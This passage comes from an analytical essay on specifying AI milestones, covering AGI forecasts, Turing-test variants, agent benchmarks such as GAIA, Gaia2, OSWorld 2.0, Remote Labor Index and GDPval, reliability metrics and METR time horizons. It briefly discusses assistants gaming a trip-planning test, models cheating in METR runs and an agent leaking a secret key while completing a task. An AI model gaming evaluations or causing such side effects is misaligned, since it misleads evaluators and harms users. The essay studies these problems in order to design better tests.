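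| Copy | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (Metaculus) | 14 October 2026 | September 2025 to May 2029 | 1,581 |
| July 2025 (Metaculus) | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1,663 |
| 31 August 2025 (Metaculus) | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 1,674 |
| 26 July 2026 (list of questions) | 23 August 2028 | not listed | about 1,800 |

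The median moved 16 months later in the roughly 11 months between the last two copies. The passage of time can explain this change, even if forecasters did not become more pessimistic about AI. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by 9 January 2026, and 50% by April 2027. By late July 2026, about 35% of their original probability lay on dates that had passed without one. If a forecaster removes those dates and scales up the rest, the new median falls in 2029.

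The actual median was earlier, August 2028, so forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic about the time remaining. The calculation is rough, because it estimates a distribution from three points and the group of forecasters changed. Still, anyone who cites the later median as evidence that AI progress slowed needs to account for this effect and show that the forecasters were thinking about AI in general rather than an Atari game.

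### Longer and better-informed tests

Metaculus has a stricter question about the first "general AI system", without the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its criteria, requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text. The tasks need only be possible for at least some humans, rather than easy for a typical graduate. In July 2026 the median for the stricter question was October 2032, about four years later than for the weaker one. Some people confuse the two. For example, whybyfire lists a two-hour Turing test among the weaker question's requirements.

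A stricter test can still miss what someone cares about. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to create truly new capabilities for itself, might satisfy the Metaculus question. The market resolves based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that does so AGI. This may match the creator's idea of AGI better than any list of tests, but other people cannot check it.

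Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, took another approach in a Metaculus question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. Manifold's *AGI When?* refers traders to his question and to the terms of a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor for possible criteria. Each of Barnett's adjectives addresses a weakness in the studies above. A long test gives judges time to return to a suspicious answer, and Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa in longer games. Informed judges know how these systems tend to fail, and in an adversarial test they look for those failures instead of making small talk.

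The adjectives still need to be defined with numbers and procedures. The Finnish games lasted many minutes but included few questions, so a specification should set a minimum for both duration and number of questions. "Informed" could mean that each judge has practised on the system beforehand and has shown in a test that they can detect an older one. A conversation test that met these requirements would provide much better evidence that a machine can sustain a conversation than a five-minute chat would. It would still reward a machine for hiding its knowledge, an undesirable trait in an assistant, and would provide little evidence of whether the machine can run an errand.

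### A worked example: planning a family trip

People make claims about present systems such as "An AI assistant can plan a family trip." Nobody can check this claim as worded, because almost any chatbot can produce something that looks like an itinerary. Here is a first attempt at a specification, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | First version |
|---|---|
| System | One named consumer product on its standard paid plan, with default settings |
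| Population of tasks | 100 trips drawn at random from requests that families with children sent to ten travel agencies last month, with their consent |
| Help and tools | The open web and up to five questions to the family; no help from anyone else |
| Human baseline | Travel agents with at least three years' experience plan the same trips with the same tools, in up to four hours each |
| Pass mark | At least 80 plans meet every requirement in the family's request, and at least as many as the agents' plans do |
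| Attempts | One per trip; the first finished plan counts |
| Budget | Two hours and $10 per trip |
| Judge | Three other travel agents, who don't know who made each plan, decide by majority |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| If the test disappears | A named university keeps 100 spare requests under seal and can run the test; if it can't, the milestone is void |

The easiest way to game this version is to send everyone to the same place. Many families ask only for somewhere warm, within their budget, with something for the children to do. An assistant could recommend one large all-inclusive resort to nearly all of them, and the judges would have to agree that the plans met the written requirements, even though the assistant had shown only that it can find one popular hotel.

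To fix this, the examiner first offers that sort of package for every trip and replaces any request that it satisfies. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA for a similar purpose, to show that their test could catch a weak system. The remaining requests will be harder and more specific, such as a trip with a grandmother who can't climb stairs and a wedding to attend on the Saturday. That makes the milestone less representative of ordinary requests, so its wording should specify trips with several competing constraints. Each family also chooses between the assistant's plan and the agent's without knowing which is which, and families must prefer the assistant's in at least 45 of the 100 cases.

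Another assistant could pass by making the family do the work. It could use its five questions to ask which flights, hotel and activities the family would like. A conscientious parent would spend an evening looking these up, and the assistant would only have to put the answers in a table. The milestone should allow only questions that the family can answer without looking anything up, and limit the family's time to 15 minutes per trip. This still leaves room for useful questions, such as those a good travel agent asks about allergies and bedtimes. The same limits apply to the human agents.

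The repaired version still uses a proxy, because judges assess a written plan rather than the trip itself. They can check that a flight exists and a hotel has rooms, but they may not notice that 40 minutes is too short to change planes with a pushchair and two tired children. Having all 100 families travel would be expensive and slow. A reasonable compromise would be to choose ten families at random, let the assistant make their bookings, and count a plan as failed if a mistake in it causes a missed connection or leaves the family without a room.

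## Choosing the tasks and the human comparison

The trip-planning milestone takes its tasks from real families and compares the assistant with experienced travel agents. Both choices make a pass more convincing but cost money. An examiner with a smaller budget could ask travel questions that have a single correct answer, or build an imitation booking site and check what the assistant does on it. Most benchmarks for general-purpose assistants use one of these three approaches.

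| Kind of task | Realism | Cost | Ease of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with one short answer | Low. The assistant finds a fact but changes nothing. | A few hours of work to write each question, and very little to mark it | Easy. A program compares the answer with the correct one. |
| Simulated environments | Medium. The assistant acts, but on invented data and imitation services. | High to build, moderate to run | Fairly easy. A program checks the actions or the result, with some help from a language model. |
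| Real paid work | High. Somebody wanted the result enough to pay for it. | High every time, because people judge each piece of work | Hard. Experts can disagree about quality. |

Some benchmarks combine these approaches. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks supplied by experts. Agents carry out the tasks in real software, and automatic graders compare the resulting files with hidden reference versions.

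### GAIA: questions with one short answer

Mialon and colleagues wanted questions that people would find simple but tedious, with answers that a program could check. They wrote a first batch and gave it to paid annotators as examples for writing more. Each question had to rely on a stable source, such as a dated version of a Wikipedia page, and have an answer that did not appear in plain text on the internet. The annotators also had to believe that an assistant able to answer such a question would help them a lot.

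The finished set has 466 questions. The 146 at Level 1 generally need at most one tool and five steps. The 245 at Level 2 need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and the 75 at Level 3 can need any number of steps and tools. Some questions come with a file, such as a spreadsheet or a photograph. The team published the answers to 166 questions and kept the answers to the other 300 secret for the leaderboard.

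One Level 1 question concerns a clinical trial on acne patients and the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, which ran from January to May 2018. The assistant has to give the actual enrolment listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The annotator who wrote the question recorded eight steps, which took eight minutes: searching for the NIH on Google, opening its site, searching there for "h pylori acne", narrowing the results to clinical trials, opening the right one, checking its dates, switching to the table view and scrolling down to the enrolment figure, which was 90. The five-step limit for Level 1 is therefore only approximate.

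The scoring program standardizes the format of an answer and then checks for an exact match, so an assistant that finds the right trial but copies the wrong row gets no credit. Mialon and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that full automation requires zero errors, since a process with 1% errors still needs a person to watch over it. The argument is sound, but it also counts against using the human score as the pass mark, because a system that matches people at 92% gets about one answer in twelve wrong and its user doesn't know which one.

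Giving each question only one correct answer also makes the questions less natural. One Level 3 question starts from a photograph that NASA published on 21 January 2006, in which one of two astronauts looks much smaller than the other. The assistant has to work out which group of astronauts the smaller one belonged to, and which member of that group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, excluding those who never flew. The answer is "White; 5876", a surname and a number of minutes. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that a real user would ask something vaguer, and that a good assistant would then cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy one, but exact matching can't reward either.

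In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 with plugins answered 30% of Level 1 questions, 10% of Level 2 and none of Level 3, or 15% overall. People answered 94%, 92% and 87% at the same levels. The 15% overstates what GPT-4 could do alone, because the researchers chose suitable plugins for each question by hand. AutoGPT, a harness in which GPT-4 chose its own tools, answered 14% of Level 1 questions and almost none of Level 2.

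The claim that solving GAIA would be a milestone rested partly on this gap. Mialon and colleagues also suggested using "t-AGI" to assess a system that solved GAIA. A t-AGI is a system that beats most human experts on most tasks when the experts have a time t to work. People took about 7 minutes on average for a Level 1 question and 18 for a Level 3 question, so t would be in that range. But solving GAIA would be weak evidence of t-AGI, because the people in the comparison were not experts in the subjects of the questions, and looking up facts is only one of many things a person can do in 18 minutes.

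The gap between assistants and humans closed in under three years. The June 2026 entry that scored 93.36% on the withheld questions came from CustomGPT.ai Research Lab. It used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family and a small Nvidia model for choosing tools. It beat the human score by about four questions in 300. Hugging Face's leaderboard also counts each entrant's best run, which favours those who try often, whereas the 2023 paper averages three runs where the researchers could automate them.

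GAIA's most important limit as a test of assistants is that no question requires booking a meeting, posting a comment or uploading a file. Mialon and colleagues left such actions out because thousands of test runs would have filled real websites with junk. An assistant can score 93% without changing anything on a user's behalf, so the score is little evidence of how well it would run the errands people want done.

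### Gaia2: errands on a simulated phone

A simulation lets the assistant act without affecting real people. *GAIA2*, co-written by two members of the original GAIA team, describes a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, chat, calendar, contacts, shopping and cabs, which the assistant operates through 101 tools. There are ten versions of the phone, each filled with data about a different fictional owner. The details are consistent across apps, so the people in the owner's messages also appear in the contacts.

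Annotators wrote 800 scenarios for these phones. The researchers then made two altered copies of 160 of them, bringing the total to 1,120. In one copy, tools fail at random and irrelevant messages arrive. In the other, the assistant loses direct access to some apps and has to send requests to other AI agents that control them.

The phone's clock keeps running while the assistant works, and events can occur in the meantime, whereas a GAIA question stays the same however long the assistant takes. In one scenario, the user wants the assistant to ask today's colleagues who is ordering the cab, and to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. In another, the user is going to view a property with a friend, and the assistant has to change the calendar if the friend writes back to suggest a different property or time.

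For each scenario, annotators list the actions that change something, such as sending a message or creating an appointment. The assistant can look up information without limit, but its own changes have to match the list. A program checks that the assistant used the right tools the right number of times, with the right details. It also checks that each action came after any others it depended on, and that the assistant met the deadlines. Where wording can vary, as in the text of an email, a language model judges whether the content is right.

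The researchers tested this procedure on 450 runs that people had marked, and it agreed with the people 98% of the time. A language model judging alone agreed only 72% of the time, and nearly half of the runs it passed were failures. Checking actions can also catch an assistant that does what the user wanted but then sends an extra message nobody requested, which a check of the final answer would miss. However, checking actions may also fail a sensible alternative. If the list contains three separate messages, one message to a group chat would presumably not match, even if the user would have been just as happy with it.

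GPT-5 scored 42% overall, but its scores differed widely between abilities. The table gives the percentage of scenarios completed, averaged over three runs, for four of the tested configurations.

| Ability | GPT-5, high thinking | GPT-5, minimal thinking | Claude 4 Sonnet, with thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out instructions | 69.2 | 31.9 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| Searching | 79.6 | 26.2 | 60.6 | 57.7 |
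| Handling ambiguous requests | 51.9 | 20.6 | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Adapting to changes | 40.4 | 19.2 | 42.1 | 17.5 |
| Meeting deadlines | 0.0 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Coping with faults and distractions | 35.4 | 13.1 | 31.2 | 20.4 |
| Working through other agents | 17.9 | 11.5 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
| Overall | 42.1 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 25.8 |

GPT-5 did best on most abilities when it thought for a long time, but completed none of the scenarios with deadlines. With minimal thinking, it completed 5% of those and did far worse on everything else. To separate slowness from poor judgment, the researchers repeated the deadline scenarios without counting the time the models spent generating text. GPT-5's score on high thinking rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's score without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Speed therefore explains about a third of GPT-5's failures on these scenarios at high thinking.

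Whoever sets a milestone has to decide whether that speed should count. Stopping the clock in the deadline scenarios would raise GPT-5's overall score to about 47%. That adjustment is fair if the milestone measures reasoning, since faster computers could remove the delay without any change to the model. But the clock should run if the milestone measures ordering cabs, because a late cab can make the user miss a train even when the assistant's plan was right.

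These results are for 2025 models, so they cannot establish how good current ones are. In a June 2026 copy of Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, GPT-5 still led with the same 42.1%, and the latest entry dated from September 2025. Developers report their own scores there, and the lack of new ones more likely reflects a loss of interest than a lack of progress.

### OSWorld 2.0: finished work and partial credit

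*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, simulates a desktop computer with ordinary office and creative software and 31 imitation websites. Its 108 workflows would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the first OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the first OSWorld, which could give the impression that AI can already operate a computer about as well as office work requires.

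In one of the new workflows, the agent files an expense claim. It follows a guide in a PDF, reads the amounts from messy receipts, and enters the claim on an old-fashioned web portal. It has to compare emails with bank records and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask. A language model plays the user and can answer only from facts the designers gave it.

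A single pass-or-fail verdict wastes information on tasks this long, so the designers wrote an average of 27 checkpoints per task and apply them to the computer's final state. They report a completion figure and a partial score. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a task counts as complete only if it earns a full score, and the partial score is the average credit over all 108 tasks.

In the best configuration the team tested, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and earned 49.5%. Their partial scores are close, but Opus completed about 58% more tasks. Most of Opus's partial score comes from tasks it left unfinished or got partly wrong, so it would be wrong to report that Opus "does 55% of office tasks". A milestone about delegating work should use full completion, because an employee whose expense claim lacks one required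 receipt may not be reimbursed. Partial credit is more useful for detecting progress before models can complete many tasks.

An agent can fully complete a task and still cause damage. In one run, an agent pushed a project to GitLab, a code-sharing site, as instructed, but included a file containing a secret access key. The designers added separate checks for such side effects to some tasks. A milestone that allows an assistant to act should include similar checks on every task, because a user would not consider a run successful if it leaked a key.

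The claim to realism also has limits. About 90% of the tasks came from a small team of trained annotators, who learned each field from video tutorials, documentation and trying out the software. Interviewing practitioners produced good tasks, but the team found it too expensive to rely on. Two people then completed every task to check that it could be done, which is good evidence that the tasks are fair but not that they resemble professionals' daily work.

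Simulations also cost money to run. The best configuration cost about $72 per task, or nearly $8,000 for one pass through the benchmark. Teams may change parts of the setup to save money, which affects comparisons. *LongHorizon-Harness* used Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus both to play the user and to judge open-ended results, whereas the benchmark's designers had used Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also let its agent run text commands directly on the machine. Its scores cover the same 108 tasks, but under noticeably different conditions.

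### Remote Labor Index: finished freelance projects

Researchers who use work that somebody has already paid for don't have to guess what professionals do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected such work in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They recruited 358 freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 per project for copies of past work. A smaller number of projects came from elsewhere on the internet, with their creators' permission.

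Checking and cleaning left 240 projects. Each consists of the client's brief, any files needed for the job, and the work the professional delivered. The projects cover 23 categories of freelance work, including product design, animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took over 100 hours. In total, the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000.

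The team first tried marking the AI's work against a detailed checklist for each project. This failed, particularly for design work, because a logo or floor plan could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Three trained people now compare the AI's files with the professional's and vote separately on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work, with the majority deciding. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's.

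Manus, a commercial product, was the best agent in October 2025, with an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were obvious. Videos were often far too short, such as eight seconds when the client had wanted eight minutes, and nearly 18% of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple interactive charts.

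By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best result rose from about six projects to just under 40 in nine months, but five projects in six still failed. Part of the gain may have come from better harnesses rather than only from better models, since the leader before these three was Claude Opus 4.6 inside Anthropic's Claude Cowork software.

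Mazeika and colleagues reported that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, and graders can agree that often just by rejecting nearly everything. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well they would agree on work that is almost good enough, and the team expects agreement to fall as the AI's work improves. The graders also know which files are the professional's. They spend an average of 11 minutes on work that typically took a day or more, so they could easily miss a fault that a client would discover a week later.

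The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that depends on a team, such as project management. It also leaves out work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. An assistant that scored 100% would be an excellent freelancer on well-specified projects, but could still be bad at finding out what a client wants.

### GDPval: office documents from 44 occupations

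For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI started from the American economy rather than a freelance marketplace. They chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP, and within each sector the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. The full set has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and property managers.

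Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal memo. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compare an AI's version of the product with the human version, without being told which is which, and say which is better or whether they are equally good.

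In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human ones. It was particularly good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. These models are now several generations old, so 47.6% is a baseline, and current models would probably score well above it.

Experts often disagree about such work. Two human graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. The team trained an automated grader that agreed with people 66% of the time, but doesn't recommend it as a full replacement for them. Removing the labels didn't always hide the source, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes. An expert's dislike of AI, or admiration for it, could therefore have affected the verdict.

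This method also takes a lot of expert time. The main results use a subset of 220 tasks. Each model did every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so grading a single model takes roughly 2,000 hours. By the same calculation, the Remote Labor Index takes under 140 hours per model, because its graders work much faster and look at one attempt per project.

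### Why two tests of paid work disagreed

The papers on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both appeared in October 2025, and both teams tested GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best score was 47.6% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who read only the GDPval paper might have concluded that AI was about to match professionals, while someone who read only the other would have thought it almost useless for paid work.

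Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. Much of the Remote Labor Index involves video, sound, 3D models and other files that a model can check only by looking or listening. Its projects also take longer, averaging 29 hours against GDPval's seven. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web.

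Results also depend on how much context the request gives. Patwardhan and colleagues included the full context of each task, although finding it out is often a large part of a real job. The models did worse when they were given less context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks for the research institute Epoch AI. They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

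A milestone should therefore name the kind of paid work it covers. "An assistant produces office documents that experts like as much as a professional's" and "an assistant completes freelance projects to a client's satisfaction" are both reasonable milestones, but models were much closer to the first than the second, so neither would have been a good substitute for the other.

### Building a human baseline

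The choice of people for a human baseline should depend on the practical question being tested, such as whether the assistant could replace the person who would otherwise do the task. Ordinary adults are suitable for finding a fact on a website, but an assistant's legal memo should be compared with the work of lawyers, probably typical ones. The GDPval experts needed a record of promotion and professional recognition, so an assistant that loses to them might still match the average person in the same job.

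The participants should be new to the tasks, and both tests of paid work are weakest on this point. In GDPval, the human version comes from professionals who drew on their own past work, and in the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who did the original job also supplied the brief. These people knew details that the AI had to infer. Freelancers who sell samples of their work may also choose their best. Giving a second freelancer the same brief as the AI for each project would show how often a person meets the standard. At the average price, repeating a random 40 projects would cost about $25,000. If the second freelancers succeeded on only 70% of them, the AI's 16.1% would look somewhat better.

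People and AI assistants need tools and time that are as equal as possible. The Gaia2 paper reports that an average annotator can solve every scenario, but more slowly than all the models. The annotators were slower partly because they used the research software's interface instead of a real phone, so the speed comparison is unfair to them. The claim that people can solve every scenario is also weaker than a measured score, since someone who can do a task will still sometimes forget a step.

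How participants are paid affects how hard they try. A fixed fee per question gives them a reason to hurry, while an hourly rate rewards slow work but not correct answers. A decent hourly wage with a bonus for accuracy is probably the best compromise. The examiner should publish the pay along with the time limit and the tools, so that others can judge how hard the participants probably tried.

It is also worth checking that people agree with the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) recruited 117 people through the website Prolific and gave them items from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, their answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. In a test of whether remarks were supportive, they matched 45% of the time, worse than guessing. The official answer for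 "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

Ying and colleagues chose subjective topics, so people would surely agree more on factual questions such as how many patients enrolled in a trial. But benchmark designers who assume that people would score near 100% can be badly wrong. Ying and colleagues also distinguish human-level performance (equal accuracy) from human-like performance (similar mistakes and doubts). A milestone for an assistant normally needs only human-level performance, because users don't want an assistant to repeat human mistakes.

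GAIA's human baseline depends heavily on how its questions were selected. Annotators drafted 623 questions, and two new annotators tried to answer each one. Mialon and colleagues calculated the human score only from questions they judged valid, meaning that both new annotators gave the same answer as the question's writer, or one did and the other made a plain mistake. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguous questions, but it also removes every question that both new annotators got wrong, including any that were clear but too hard. Only 68% of drafts passed this check unchanged, and only 47% did at Level 3.

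By this definition, at least one of the two annotators was right on every valid question, so the human score could not have fallen below 50%. A score of 92% means that one of the two was wrong on about 16% of the valid questions. Counting only the better answer to each question would raise the human score to 100%.

The researchers also typed each question into a search engine and looked only at the first page of results. This was enough to answer 7.4% of Level 1 questions and none of the others, or about 2% of the whole set. All three comparisons involve people answering GAIA questions, but they lead to different conclusions.

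| Human comparison | Human score | GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 (15%) | Best entry, June 2026 (93.36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, first page of results only | About 2% | Ahead | Ahead |
| One annotator working alone | 92% | Far behind | Just ahead |
| The better of two annotators on each question | 100% | Far behind | Behind |

The middle row is the most reasonable comparison, but it sets the machine's best run against the average of single human attempts. The annotators also differed from the "average human" in Mialon and colleagues' claim about general intelligence. All were based in the United States, and the published breakdown suggests that all had degrees. They came from the same pool as the question writers, so many had probably had practice with the format.

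A random sample of adults would probably score lower. If they scored 70%, for example, AI would have reached the milestone well before June 2026, because the agent Leni had already scored 75.2% on the public questions. Measuring the adults' score would be cheap by the standards of AI research. At the annotators' speed, one person would need about 80 hours to answer all 466 questions, so having five people attempt each one would cost about $6,000 at the $15 an hour that Ying and colleagues paid.

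## Setting the pass mark: reliability, task length and cost

GAIA's human score and the AI scores that people compare with it are averages over questions. An average is a poor pass mark for an assistant because it doesn't show whether the failures are predictable. Suppose two assistants each complete 90% of their errands. One always succeeds at nine kinds of errand and always fails at a tenth, so its users soon learn to do that kind themselves. The other fails at random on one errand in ten, so its users have to check everything.

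### Success once and success every time

Researchers can tell these two assistants apart by running each task several times. Let p be the chance that an assistant completes a given task on one run. If the runs are independent, the chances over k tries are:

- success in at least one of k tries, written pass@k: 1 − (1 − p)^k
- success in all k tries, written pass^k: p^k

A benchmark score averages these values over all the tasks. The assistant with predictable failures scores 90% on both measures for any k, because repeating a task never changes the result. The assistant that fails at random is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

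In practice, examiners don't know p, so they estimate it from a handful of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the usual estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, notes that this estimate is unbiased. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, and this method overestimates on average.

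Requiring at least one success in several tries is a fair measure when somebody can easily recognise a good result. For example, a programmer can run eight versions of a fix through the same tests and keep one that works. Requiring success in every try suits routine work that nobody checks, such as paying the same supplier every month.

If the errands are a random mixture, both assistants have a 43% chance of completing eight different errands in a row (0.9^8), although the user of the predictable one can improve the odds by not giving it the errands it can't do. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single errand. An assistant that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of finishing a ten-step errand (0.95^10), assuming that one mistake ruins the errand and the assistant never corrects its mistakes. It would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to finish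 95% of ten-step errands.

### Princeton's measurements of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost. Robustness is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when instructions are rephrased, tools are faulty or data formats change. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

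The team tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on GAIA's public questions and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. It ran each task five times, then again with five paraphrases of the instructions and with tools that failed a fifth of the time. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The average excludes safety because good behaviour on 99% of tasks could otherwise hide a catastrophe on the other 1%.

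Over those two years of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, though accuracy rose a great deal. Models handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models' stated confidence was closer on average to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, it was not a noticeably better guide to which answers were right, which is what users need when deciding which ones to check.

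*Benchmark: GAIA*, a page of the team's online dashboard, lists each agent's scores. The table shows six of the fifteen agents. The last column is an estimate based on the accuracy and consistency scores.

| Accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Reliability | Rank by reliability | Consistency of outcome | Two runs of a task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 1 | 0.84 | 3 | 0.84 | 74% |
| 68.5% | 4 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.84 | 64% |
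| 62.8% | 5 | 0.79 | 8 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 54.7% | 6 | 0.82 | 6 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 25.7% | 14 | 0.82 | 5 | 0.82 | 20% |
| 12.9% | 15 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.84 | 8% |

The most reliable agent ranked fourth for accuracy. Its high reliability score came largely from well-calibrated confidence (0.97, against 0.79 for the most accurate agent), and it handled rephrased questions worse than the most accurate agent did. An agent that got three in four questions wrong ranked fifth for reliability.

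That result follows from the definition of consistency. For a task with success rate p, the outcome score is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 whether the agent always completes the task or always fails it. The least accurate agent therefore matched the most accurate one on this measure. The definition may also explain part of the lag that Rabanser and colleagues found. As an agent improves from hopeless to mediocre, it starts to succeed occasionally on tasks it used to always fail, so its consistency tends to drop.

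Their reliability score is useful for diagnosis but would make a bad pass mark on its own, because an agent can earn a high score by failing consistently. Requiring success in all k runs is better because it rules this out. The estimates in the last column use the identity (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), with a small correction for having only five runs. By these estimates, the agent with 62.8% accuracy loses most of its lead over the one with 54.7% when an agent has to succeed at a task twice.

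The study has limits. It used a single harness for each benchmark and a language model to judge safety violations, and the weights in the overall score are a matter of opinion, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They also discarded 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because another group had found errors in them. Wrong answer keys make an agent look overconfident when it is confident in a correct answer.

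### How METR measures a time horizon

An assistant that is reliable on five-minute tasks may be useless on projects that take a day. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon, the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

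METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. When METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

The model then attempts the same tasks. METR uses a small practice set to choose a harness, then launches six runs of each task in the main set. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which summarises the earlier procedure, gives about eight. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated, since counting those would lengthen the horizon.

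The next step is to fit a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. Zhao writes the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, or h × 4^(−1/β).

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. These figures describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

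At its 50% horizon, a model may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5's users could therefore do much better than 50% by finding out which tasks it can handle.

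### Why the 50% and 80% horizons are so far apart

Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is nearly eleven times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had offered a simple model that makes the gap smaller. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

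P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that a long task might consist of many subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under this model the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that gives about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. The next table extends the comparison to higher success rates. The second column applies this model to the 50% horizon alone, and the third uses the logistic curve through both of METR's figures.

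| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

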